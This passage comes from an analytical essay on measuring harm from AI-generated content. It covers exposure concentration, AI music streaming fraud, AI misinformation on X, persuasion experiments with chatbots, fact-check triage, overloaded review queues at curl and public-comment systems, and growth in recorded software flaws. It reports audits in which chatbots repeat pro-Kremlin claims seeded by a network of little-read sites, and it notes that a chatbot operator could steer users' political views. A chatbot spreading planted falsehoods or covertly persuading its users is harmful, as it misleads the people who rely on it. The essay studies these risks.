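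Real exposure can be close to the second case. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users and worked out which posts could have appeared in their feeds before the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of exposures to posts from Russian influence accounts. Exposure was heaviest among people who strongly identified as Republicans.

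In the last month of the campaign, the average user was exposed to about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. If the top 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian posts that month, they were exposed to an average of about 280 a day and everyone else to about one, so the overall average of four would describe very few users. The exact degree of concentration is uncertain because the top 1% of the 1,500 people surveyed is only about 15 people.

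Few earlier campaigns have figures this detailed. Lai and colleagues observe that most work on influence operations consists of unsystematic case studies, which leaves researchers without a baseline for judging whether generative AI has changed anything. A useful baseline would include total views, the number of viewers, and the share of views that went to the most exposed 1%.

### AI-generated music on Deezer

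The music-streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. AI-generated tracks draw only 1–3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, which usually means that software played the tracks to collect royalties. If 85% is still right, genuine listening to AI music accounts for 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

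Part of this large gap between output and audience comes from the different denominators. The uploads are all new tracks, while the streams cover the whole catalogue, including decades of old favourites. New songs by human musicians would also look less popular on this comparison. A fairer measure would be the AI-generated tracks' share of streams among all tracks uploaded in the same month.

Deezer also keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, and its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason for the low listening figures. The 1–3% share therefore comes from a service that tries to limit the audience for these tracks, and it could be much higher on a service that recommended them freely.

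Counting people gives a very different impression. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that, of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. The two impressions are compatible because one track among hundreds is enough to put someone in the 57%.

Counting people with at least one AI track also magnifies detection errors. Deezer says that its software wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. At one in 10,000, someone with 1,000 human-made tracks would have about a 10% chance of at least one false flag. Errors alone could explain the 57% only if people typically had more than 8,000 tracks each, so most of the 57% probably do have an AI track. The median share of AI tracks per person would be less sensitive to these errors and a better measure of what people listen to.

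View counts can overstate how many people content reaches, because software can produce views as well as content. Fraudulent streams can also do harm without reaching anyone, because streaming services pay royalties from a finite pool and every fraudulent payment leaves less for musicians, as WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains. This harm should be measured by the money diverted. Deezer withholds royalties from the fraudulent streams it detects, so only the ones it misses divert money there.

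Most fraudulent streams on Deezer are of music that isn't AI-generated. Fraud made up 8% of all streams on the platform in 2025. Even if AI tracks had 3% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, they would account for less than a third of the fraud.

### AI-generated misleading posts on X

On X, misleading posts that are AI-generated seem to get more views than their share of posts would suggest. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025. They found the posts through Community Notes, where users write corrections that become public only if people with different views rate them helpful. The notes on 6,024 posts, or 7.3%, indicated that the content was AI-generated. These posts received 40% more views on average than the others, or about 10% of all views in the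 sample.

AI-generated posts were more likely to include a picture or video and to be about entertainment, and they tended to come from accounts with fewer followers. After adjusting for differences like these, Drolsbach and colleagues found a gap of 12%. The 40% figure is the right measure of how much viewing AI posts received. The 12% figure is better evidence of whether AI generation itself helps a post spread, although an observational study can't settle that.

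The sample includes only posts that somebody noticed and corrected with a note, so it can't be used to estimate the reach of a typical AI-generated post on X. There may be a vast number of AI-generated posts with almost no views. Deezer has many tracks with almost no listeners, and its figures include them because it counts every track it detects.

Drolsbach and colleagues also had a language model rate how believable and harmful each post was. It rated 77% of AI-generated posts as low in believability, compared with 62% of the others, and 38% as low in harmfulness, compared with 28%. It rated about 5% of each group as highly harmful. The model's input indicated that users had flagged every post as misleading, which may have lowered its believability ratings, but human coders who compared pairs of posts mostly agreed with its ratings.

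Combining these ratings with the view counts can reverse the ranking. If posts with different ratings got equal numbers of views within each group, the average AI-generated post would account for about 20% more views of content with medium or high harmfulness than the average other post, but 16% fewer views of content with medium or high believability. Neither number measures harm, because the ratings are only guesses about readers, and the study didn't measure what readers came to believe.

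### Articles that people don't read but chatbots might

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. But few people visit its sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, estimated that the network's main English-language site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month.

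The network is close to harmless when measured by direct readers alone, but this measure misses the people its articles can reach through chatbots. Chatbots learn from text on the web, and many search it before they answer, so even an article with no human readers can influence what a chatbot tells people. Publishing more articles might therefore matter even if nobody reads them directly, because a search is then more likely to return one, especially on subjects that few reliable outlets have covered.

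Two audits from 2025 got very different results when they measured how often chatbots repeat false claims. NewsGuard tested 10 chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and 33% of the 450 answers repeated them. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues analysed 416 answers from four chatbots and found that 5% repeated false claims.

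The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request for an article promoting it, as a propagandist might make. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 5% of answers to neutral questions and 47% of answers to the other two kinds of prompt, and 98% of its real users ask neutral questions. It would score 33% on NewsGuard's mix of prompts but repeat the claims to about 6% of its users. These figures are invented, but they show that the same chatbot could produce both headline rates. The audits also covered different claims and chatbots, which could explain some of the gap.

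A chatbot that repeats a claim may not have got it from the network, since many of these claims also circulate elsewhere. Links are better evidence of the source, and the two audits' results are much closer on this measure. NewsGuard found links to the network in 56 of 450 answers (12%), and Alyukov and colleagues found references to it in 8% of theirs. The references in the second audit were mostly on subjects with little reliable coverage, and often came with a warning that the source was doubtful. This fits a shortage of good sources better than a successful campaign to manipulate chatbots. It also suggests that reliable outlets could help by publishing on the neglected subjects.

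Both percentages measure how chatbots respond to prompts that the researchers wrote. They don't measure reach, because the audits don't show how many people ask those questions. Estimating prevalence would require sampling the answers that chatbots gave to users, as YouTube samples views. The companies that run the chatbots hold those records. These companies have also replaced most of the models tested in 2025, so the old rates may not apply to current ones.

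### When output and reach are the same

On a public platform, a million posts can compete for the same few readers. In a private conversation with a chatbot, nearly every answer has a reader because somebody asked for it, so the factor r is about one and the number of harmful answers is again a reasonable measure of exposure. Correcting that number for "low reach" would be a mistake, because a million answers with one reader each may reach a million people.

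Ten thousand harmful chatbot answers could go to 10,000 people who each had one brief conversation, or to 10 people who talked to a chatbot every night for months. An analyst should therefore report how many people received harmful answers and how many each person received. Outsiders can't easily collect either figure because the conversations are private and have no public view counts.

Output and reach also differ when a program requests the content and no person is waiting to read it. The program can request a million messages from a model overnight and discard nearly all of them. If it sends messages to strangers, the relevant number is how many people open one.

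Reach is also a poor guide to the harm done by intimate images. Someone may generate a sexual picture of a former partner and send it to that person's employer. The picture has one viewer, but the former partner may lose their job. An extortionist may send such a picture only to the person it depicts and threaten to publish it. The victim may be frightened enough to pay even though nobody else has seen it.

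A wider audience usually makes this kind of harm worse, so views are still worth recording. But one view among billions can't noticeably change a platform's prevalence figure, and a moderator who ranked cases by views would review the extortion victim's case last.

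## Measuring what exposure changes in belief and behaviour

View counts show how many people an item could have influenced. To learn whether it influenced them, a researcher has to measure its effect, which is the change in belief, behaviour or loss that exposure causes, compared with no exposure.

A randomised experiment can estimate how much seeing a rumour changes what people believe. Researchers pick half of a group by chance and show them the rumour, show the other half something unrelated, and then ask everyone the same question. The two halves are alike on average, so the difference between their answers estimates the effect. Asking only people who came across the rumour on their own doesn't isolate this effect, because people tend to follow accounts they agree with and many of them may have believed something similar already.

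The second step is to multiply by real exposure:

total effect = sum over items of (people who saw the item × average effect on each)

Suppose a false post lowers the share of its readers who plan to get a vaccine by 2 percentage points. If 10,000 people see it, 200 fewer people plan to get vaccinated. An accurate but alarming news story lowers the share by only half a point, but 4 million people see it, so 20,000 fewer people plan to get vaccinated, which is 100 times as much damage.

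The multiplication assumes that an item has as much effect in someone's feed as in a survey, where researchers pay participants to read it. It also assumes that effects add up, so that the tenth alarming story does as much as the first.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, tested the common claim that misinformation on social media kept Americans from getting COVID-19 vaccines. They ran experiments with 18,725 participants to measure how vaccine content changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They could not test every link this way, so they used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effects of 13,206 links. They then combined these predictions with data on what roughly 233 million American Facebook users had seen.

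According to VaccineNation, the best predictor of a story's effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk. Both accurate and false stories can imply this. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts a false post about microchips in the vaccine with a factual article about a healthy young person who died after being vaccinated.

Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered vaccination intentions more per view than unflagged posts that encouraged scepticism, but few people saw them. Unflagged stories about rare deaths after vaccination were among the most viewed on Facebook. In total, unflagged content that encouraged scepticism lowered vaccination intentions 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. Since it was less persuasive per view, it must have had more than 46 times as many views. An analyst who counted only flagged falsehoods would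 have missed about 98% of the combined effect.

The 46-fold figure doesn't mean that true stories did 46 times as much damage as false ones. Fact-checkers can't check everything, so the unflagged group may include falsehoods. If Facebook showed posts to fewer people after fact-checkers flagged them, fact-checking also partly explains why the total for flagged posts is small.

Intentions are also only an indirect measure of behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, Allen and colleagues estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the sceptical content, but the estimate depends on how many people act on their stated intentions. Whether a drop in intention counts as harm also depends on values. MIT Sloan (2024) calls the mainstream stories misleading, but a reader could reasonably want to know about a death that doctors were investigating. Counting every drop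 as harm leaves out the benefit of informing people.

### What conversations with chatbots change

Researchers have tested AI-written persuasion in much the same way, mostly with chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with one of 19 language models, which argued for one side. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. The most advanced models moved average agreement by about 9 to 12 points, relative to people who had no such chat.

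Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to move. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for candidates in real elections. In the 2024 American presidential race, a chat moved ratings by a couple of points on a 100-point scale. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially more than campaign ads achieve. The shifts were larger among about 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, and largest among 500 people who discussed a ballot measure on psychedelics in Massachusetts. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the results would hold in a real campaign.

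*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations. AI moved agreement by about 14 points, elite competitive debaters by 8 and professional canvassers by 7. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

AI's advantage over debaters came largely from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Cheap text can therefore increase the effect of a single conversation, even if nobody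 would read another thousand posts.

These results don't carry over directly to mass-produced posts, which people read without replying. In the 2025 experiments, a chat with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. Even that effect requires people to read all 200 words. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from interaction, so the size of the difference between a chat and a message is uncertain.

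Both studies found little benefit from tailoring a message to its reader. In the 2025 experiments, tailoring added 0.4 points on average, which is a reason to doubt that cheap tailoring makes each political message much more harmful. Tailoring did greatly increase clicks in the phishing trial by Heiding and colleagues. Unlike a political argument, which can work on many people unchanged, a phishing email has to look as if it concerns the recipient.

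### How much of the effect lasts

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a persuasive video and questioned participants again five weeks later. The two were about equally effective both times. The table shows the chatbot result beside the others.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Effect right after the chat | Effect later |
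|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o | Agreement with a political statement, 0–100 | About 10 points | 36–42% of it after one month |
| Lin and colleagues (2025), US election | Rating of candidates, 0–100 | About 2 points | About a third of it after more than a month |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Share of people who support a policy | About 13 percentage points | About 5 percentage points after five weeks |
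| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Agreement with a political statement, 0–100 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The starting figure in the last row is slightly lower than the 14 points above because it covers only conversations with people who answered the later survey. For those people, the immediate effect was nearly seven times as large as the lasting one.

Which figure matters depends on when people act. A fraud victim may send money within the hour, so the immediate effect is the right one. For an election six months away, the later figure is a much better estimate. Participants in the 2026 study could also decide on the spot to give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable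 effect on a new decision to donate.

### What it costs to persuade one person

An effect and a price together give the cost per person persuaded:

cost per person persuaded = cost of reaching one person / share of those reached who change their minds

Chen and colleagues used this formula to compare chatbots with political advertising. They paid for Meta ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot about politics. Ads costing $199.74 produced 55 conversations, or $3.63 each, and running the model added about 5 cents per conversation. They assumed that the lasting effect of 5 percentage points in their experiment would also hold for these people. That gives $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74 per person persuaded.

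| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chatbot, people recruited through ads | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chatbot, ads plus a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |

AI accounts for only 5 cents of the $3.68, so a free model would lower the cost per person persuaded from $74 to $73. Nearly all the money is spent on getting people to start talking to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad that offered payment, only 73 wrote at least two messages.

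The ranking of chatbots above advertisements is much less secure. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video advertisement's effect would persist outside a survey. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used 1% for the advertisement but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. At 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded, a tenth of the chatbot's cost with ad recruitment. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may favour the chatbot. They also describe the results as costs per vote, although the experiments measured support for policies such as lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, and someone can change their mind about such a policy and still vote for the same party.

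Paying to reach people is therefore the main cost for a campaign that has to find its own audience, but not for a company whose chatbot people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that runs one could influence its users without buying advertisements, by deciding which positions its model will argue for.

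### A propaganda site that increased its output

Experiments can show what AI-written text could do, but few studies follow a propagandist who has started using it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025) examined a website with ties to Russia that adopted generative AI. The site then produced more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, its AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as its earlier ones.

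So output rose and the effect per reader held steady. Whether harm rose depends on whether the extra articles found new readers.

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) describes Russia's best-known campaign, around the 2016 American election, as an operation with 400 staff that published almost 1,000 items a week and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. Despite that reach, researchers still debate the campaign's impact, according to the paper. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the campaign on Twitter and changes in people's attitudes or votes. Exposure was heaviest among strong Republicans, who had little room to move further in the direction the campaign favoured.

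### Sorting false claims by what they could cause

An experiment on every false claim would take too long for a fact-checker or regulator who has to decide what to deal with today. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) tried a quicker method in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*. They took 112 fact checks that the British charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 about content that was, or might have been, AI-generated. They asked four questions about each claim, stopping at the first "no".

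| Question | Claims that dropped out | Claims left |
|---|---|---|
| Is it false in a way that matters? | 17 | 95 |
| Could acting on it cause a specific harm? | 19 | 76 |
| Did enough people see and believe it? | 24 | 52 |
| Could those people act on it, and would they want to? | 6 | 46 |

By this method, 66 of the 112 claims (58.9%) had no or limited potential to cause a specific harm, such as a financial loss, an assault or a dangerous health decision.

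One of them was a video of a cruise ship dumping human waste into the sea. It passed the first question because the event never happened, and the second because people who believed it might turn against cruise companies. It failed the third because that harm would take thousands of believers, and although the video had more than 1.8 million views, the responses were overwhelmingly sceptical. A ranking by views would have put it near the top. Of the 112 claims, 22 had at least a million views, and more than half of those had little or no potential for specific harm.

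A claim can also do enormous damage even if few people encounter it. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues give the example of a theory, published in an academic journal, that HIV does not cause AIDS. Few South Africans had heard of it in 2000, but President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed the country's health policy as a result.

The 58.9% figure applies only to these 112 claims, not to AI-generated disinformation in general. Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking, so harmless material probably makes up a larger share of everything people generate. AI's role was also uncertain in many cases, and Full Fact was unequivocal about it in only 33 of the 112.

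For the 46 remaining claims, the researchers concluded that the conditions for harm were present, but they did not show that any harm followed. Their evidence on belief came partly from audience responses, and people who post a comment may be more sceptical than those who watch without commenting. The table also can't show which obstacle to harm is the most common, because claims dropped out once they failed a question. Only six claims failed the last question, but some that had already dropped out might have failed it as well.

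### Whether fears about volume are overblown

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that fears about the volume of AI-generated misinformation are overblown. They argue that people who want false stories could already find more than they had time to read, and that most other people pay such stories little attention. On this view, demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so a larger supply changes little.

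The evidence on cost and exposure mostly supports those who think the threat is exaggerated. Chen and colleagues spent almost all their money on getting attention, and flagged falsehoods on Facebook had a small total effect because few people saw them. Exaggerating the threat may also do harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite research linking alarm about misinformation to lower confidence in democracy and more support for restrictions on speech. A misleading count of fake posts could therefore do harm by causing alarm, even if the posts themselves did not.

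Critics reply that a small effect can decide a close contest. Suppose 5 million people vote and the winner leads by 5,000. If a campaign reaches a tenth of the voters and persuades one in 200 of those to switch from the winner to the loser, 2,500 people switch and the result is a tie. A simple experiment would need about 300,000 participants to detect an effect of half a percentage point reliably, so a smaller study that finds no effect can't rule out one of that size. This is a good argument against calling small effects harmless, but it doesn't show that AI will decide elections, because almost anything else could also decide a race that close, including the other side's use of AI.

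Critics also argue that harm accumulates, but whether it does depends on how effects fade. If 40% of an effect remained after one month and the loss continued at that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months. But in the 2026 experiments, 14% remained after a median of ten months, which suggests that some of the change fades much more slowly. Suppose someone sees a message every month for five years, and each one moves their opinion by 0.1 points. The total would never exceed about 0.17 points at that constant rate of loss, but would reach nearly a full point if 14% of each change were permanent. A study that stops after one month can't show which case is closer to the truth. Nobody has shown that effects add up this neatly, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) notes that repetition can itself make a claim seem truer.

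A slow loss of trust is even harder to detect. An experiment compares people who saw a fake with people who did not, but if years of fakes have made everyone more suspicious, the control group has changed too and the comparison misses the change. Researchers need to compare places or periods that differed in exposure for a long time. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite one such study, by Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof, of how tabloid newspapers influenced English attitudes to the European Union. It found that a boycott of The Sun on Merseyside, which began in 1989, made people there less Eurosceptic.

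The cruise-ship video shows why trust should be measured separately. By the four questions, the video has little potential for specific harm because viewers recognised it as fake. But people who see enough fakes may begin to dismiss genuine footage of pollution too, even if they never believed a fake. A survey could track this by showing genuine videos to a new random sample of people each year and recording how many they dismiss as fake.

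## Measuring harm when volume overloads people and institutions

Overload is the best argument for counting items, because the volume itself causes the harm. A false report takes up staff time even if nobody believes it. But the count means little until someone compares it with how many items the institution can process.

### How delay grows in a queue

Suppose an office can process 50 reports a day and takes them in the order they arrive. Reports come in at random times, and some take longer than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time a report spends in the office, including both waiting and review, is

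T = 1 / (μ − λ) days

where μ is the number of reports the office can process in a day and λ is the number that arrive. The formula applies only when λ is smaller than μ. Multiplying T by λ gives the average number of reports in the office at any moment.

| Reports arriving per day | Average time in the office | Average number in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 day | 4 |
| 45 | 0.2 day | 9 |
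| 48 | 0.5 day | 24 |
| 49 | 1 day | 49 |
| 55 | Keeps rising | Grows by about 5 a day |

Reports wait even when the office has spare capacity on average, because staff can't use a quiet Monday to process what arrives on Tuesday. The less spare capacity they have, the longer they take to clear the backlog from a busy day.

An extra report can therefore do much more damage when the office is already busy. Going from 40 reports a day to 41 adds about half a report to the average number in the office, while going from 48 to 49 adds 25. Quadrupling the volume from 10 to 40 a day lengthens the average time by less than a tenth of a day, but a further 20% rise, to 48, adds 0.4 of a day.

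In real offices, staff hurry or cut corners when they fall behind. Reports also often arrive in bursts, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. But delay still rises steeply as the workload nears capacity in almost any queue with irregular arrivals.

### When reviewers can't tell which reports are urgent

An office that can recognise urgent reports can still handle them quickly when volume is high. Suppose 5 of the 49 daily reports are emergencies, and staff can spot them at a glance and drop everything else. The emergencies then spend 1/(50 − 5), or about 0.02, of a day in the office instead of a whole day, while the other 44 reports wait longer.

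Police often can't tell which CyberTipline reports to investigate first. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn, David Thiel and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 66 people who work with the hotline. Officers had more reports than they could investigate, but choosing where to start was the harder problem. A report that would lead to someone abusing a child could look much the same as one that wouldn't, and platforms often left out details that would have helped officers tell them apart.

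These interviews are good evidence that the queue exists and that officers can't sort it well. They can't show how many urgent cases waited too long, because nobody knows what the uninvestigated reports would have led to. The hotline's yearly total can't show that number either, since it mixes very different kinds of report.

### Security reports to curl

The open-source project curl has one of the best public records of an overloaded review team. Its software transfers data over the internet and has billions of installations. Outsiders who think they have found a security flaw report it privately, and experienced maintainers check the claim. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that in September 2025 the project was getting three or four reports a week, and that someone on its seven-person security team usually replied within an hour. Only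 a small fraction of the reports described a real vulnerability.

The curl project used to pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for valid reports of flaws. Language models made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that did not exist, and the project ended the bounty in January 2026. In its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed incentives to invent problems "in bad faith that cause overload and abuse". *curl security moves again* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se, explains that the project also moved its reports to a different website, but decided this was a mistake and moved them back in March. The project did not bring back the reward.

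In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg said that fabricated reports had given way to a large volume of good ones, but this did not relieve the team. Each report took between hours and days to assess. The better ones took longer because a reviewer can quickly dismiss an obvious fabrication but has to work through a plausible claim. Many were duplicates, since several people run the same tools on the same code, and others described real bugs that posed no security risk.

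By late October about 10 new reports were arriving each day, and sorting them took up most of Stenberg's week, according to Stenberg's newsletter *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That is about 20 times the rate of a year earlier. Assuming an average of four hours per report, the workload would have risen from 14 hours a week to 280, the full working week of seven people. With an increase like that, a team that once replied within an hour could run out of time.

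Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects advice from people who dislike AI that the maintainers should ignore these reports. He says most of them are accurate and that ignoring a real vulnerability would leave users exposed. According to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, the October 2026 release came with 24 published vulnerabilities, and the maintainers also prepared 55 patches for older versions. The flood of reports has made curl safer in some ways, so an analyst who counted every report as harm would count many beneficial ones as harmful.

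Next, on October 26, the project began handling flaws of low and medium severity in public so that more people can help, as Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Each report still takes as much work, but the project hopes to spread that work over more people, which would raise μ in the queue model. The drawback is that attackers learn about the flaws slightly earlier. The project also limited every contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI.

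In November curl received a single e-mail listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a free service from the AI company Anthropic that checks important open-source software. The maintainers had asked for the scan. The accompanying analysis rated one as medium severity and 44 as low, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). Nine days later the maintainers had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged almost all the rest to be ordinary bugs, Stenberg reported in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. The five confirmed vulnerabilities matter most to curl's users, but the maintainers had to examine all 45 claims.

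### Magazines, conferences and public comments

The American science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had met the same problem earlier. In the first 20 days of February 2023, it received about 700 ordinary stories and 500 machine-written ones. Its editor, Neil Clarke, then closed submissions to everyone for several weeks. The people who lost most were writers who had nothing to do with the machine-written stories and could no longer submit their own. Those machine-written stories were mostly poor and almost nobody outside the magazine read them, so a measure of reach would have put their harm near zero.

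In October 2025 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. It said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that language models had made them easy to write. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, but the field also grew quickly in those years, and the totals can't show how much of the rise came from generated text.

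Government agencies face a different risk when they ask for comments on a proposed rule, because people may take the number of comments as a measure of public opinion. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry submitted 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, many under the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million supporting net neutrality, under invented names.

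American agencies are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes, so a million copies of a comment should have no more influence than one. But the copies could still hide what other people had written. When Ryan Singel, then at Stanford, set aside form letters and duplicates from the comments on the FCC's 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, about 800,000 distinct comments remained, and 99.7% of them opposed the repeal.

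That method depends on fake comments resembling each other. Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, showed in 2019 how easily software can defeat it. Weiss used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance and submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. Volunteers who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency which comments to discard.

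The *Los Angeles Times* reported that in 2025 an air-quality agency in Southern California received more than 20,000 emails opposing proposed limits on gas appliances, many sent through an AI-assisted advocacy platform. When staff contacted a few of the people named as senders, some said they had not written to the agency. The agency's board rejected the proposal, but it is unclear whether the emails changed any votes. An agency could learn more by asking a random sample of commenters to confirm their comments than by publishing the total, because it could then estimate how many comments are authentic.

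### Recorded, exploited and repaired software flaws

Researchers can test whether harm rises with the number of software flaws, because they record the flaws and also track which ones attackers use. By November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws added that year to CVE, the public list that gives each flaw a number. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports another count, of 48,150 for all of 2025. Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that, according to VulnCheck, researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI.

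VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws grew by 1,363 over the same months, about 1.4% of the number of flaws recorded. The ratio was also 1.4% in the first half of the year. If VulnCheck counted the same way both times, newly exploited flaws rose from about 80 a month before July to nearly 200 a month afterwards, roughly in proportion to the number recorded.

Over a longer period, the number of exploited flaws grew much more slowly than the number recorded. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts the ratio of exploited to recorded flaws at 2.7% in late 2023, almost twice the later figure. In the first half of 2026, recorded flaws rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. Using the recorded total to measure attacks would therefore have exaggerated their growth, though attacks did grow.

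The ratio also has weaknesses. It compares the flaws attackers were first seen using in a period with the flaws recorded in that period, and these are often different flaws. The median gap between publication and exploitation was 80 days for flaws that entered the catalogue in the first half of 2026, so some flaws published in 2026 will enter it in 2027. A fairer test follows each group of flaws for the same length of time. Garrity found that attackers used about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2025 (194) and 2024 (196), even though far more flaws were available.

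More organisations can now add flaws to the CVE list, which raises the denominator without making any software less safe. The website Zero Day Clock therefore publishes the two counts side by side and does not divide one by the other. Definitions also differ. Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Google's count is much smaller than VulnCheck's, but both rose.

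Recording a flaw doesn't create it, and finding it first lets the developers repair it. What matters for overload is whether repairs keep up. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws found in open-source software through Project Glasswing, in which the company and its partners search important software with its Mythos model. By November 2, 2026, the project had produced 37,966 findings, of which the ledger listed 7,349:

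| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

Only 4% of the listed flaws were marked as fixed, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings. Anthropic's reviewers were also behind. By October the company had checked about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand, and described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. OSS Scanner sends unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them, which shortens Anthropic's review queue but lengthens the queue at the projects.

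In the eight weeks before November 2, the project added 11,813 findings, about 215 a day, while the ledger gained 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck's count of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. A duplicate adds no danger, but someone has to compare it with earlier reports before closing it.

The ledger almost certainly undercounts repairs. It leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. VulnCheck had found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed. By the end of November, confirmed patches had risen to 629, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though some of the increase may be earlier fixes recorded late.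 Even so, only about 12% of the 5,087 findings had a confirmed patch.

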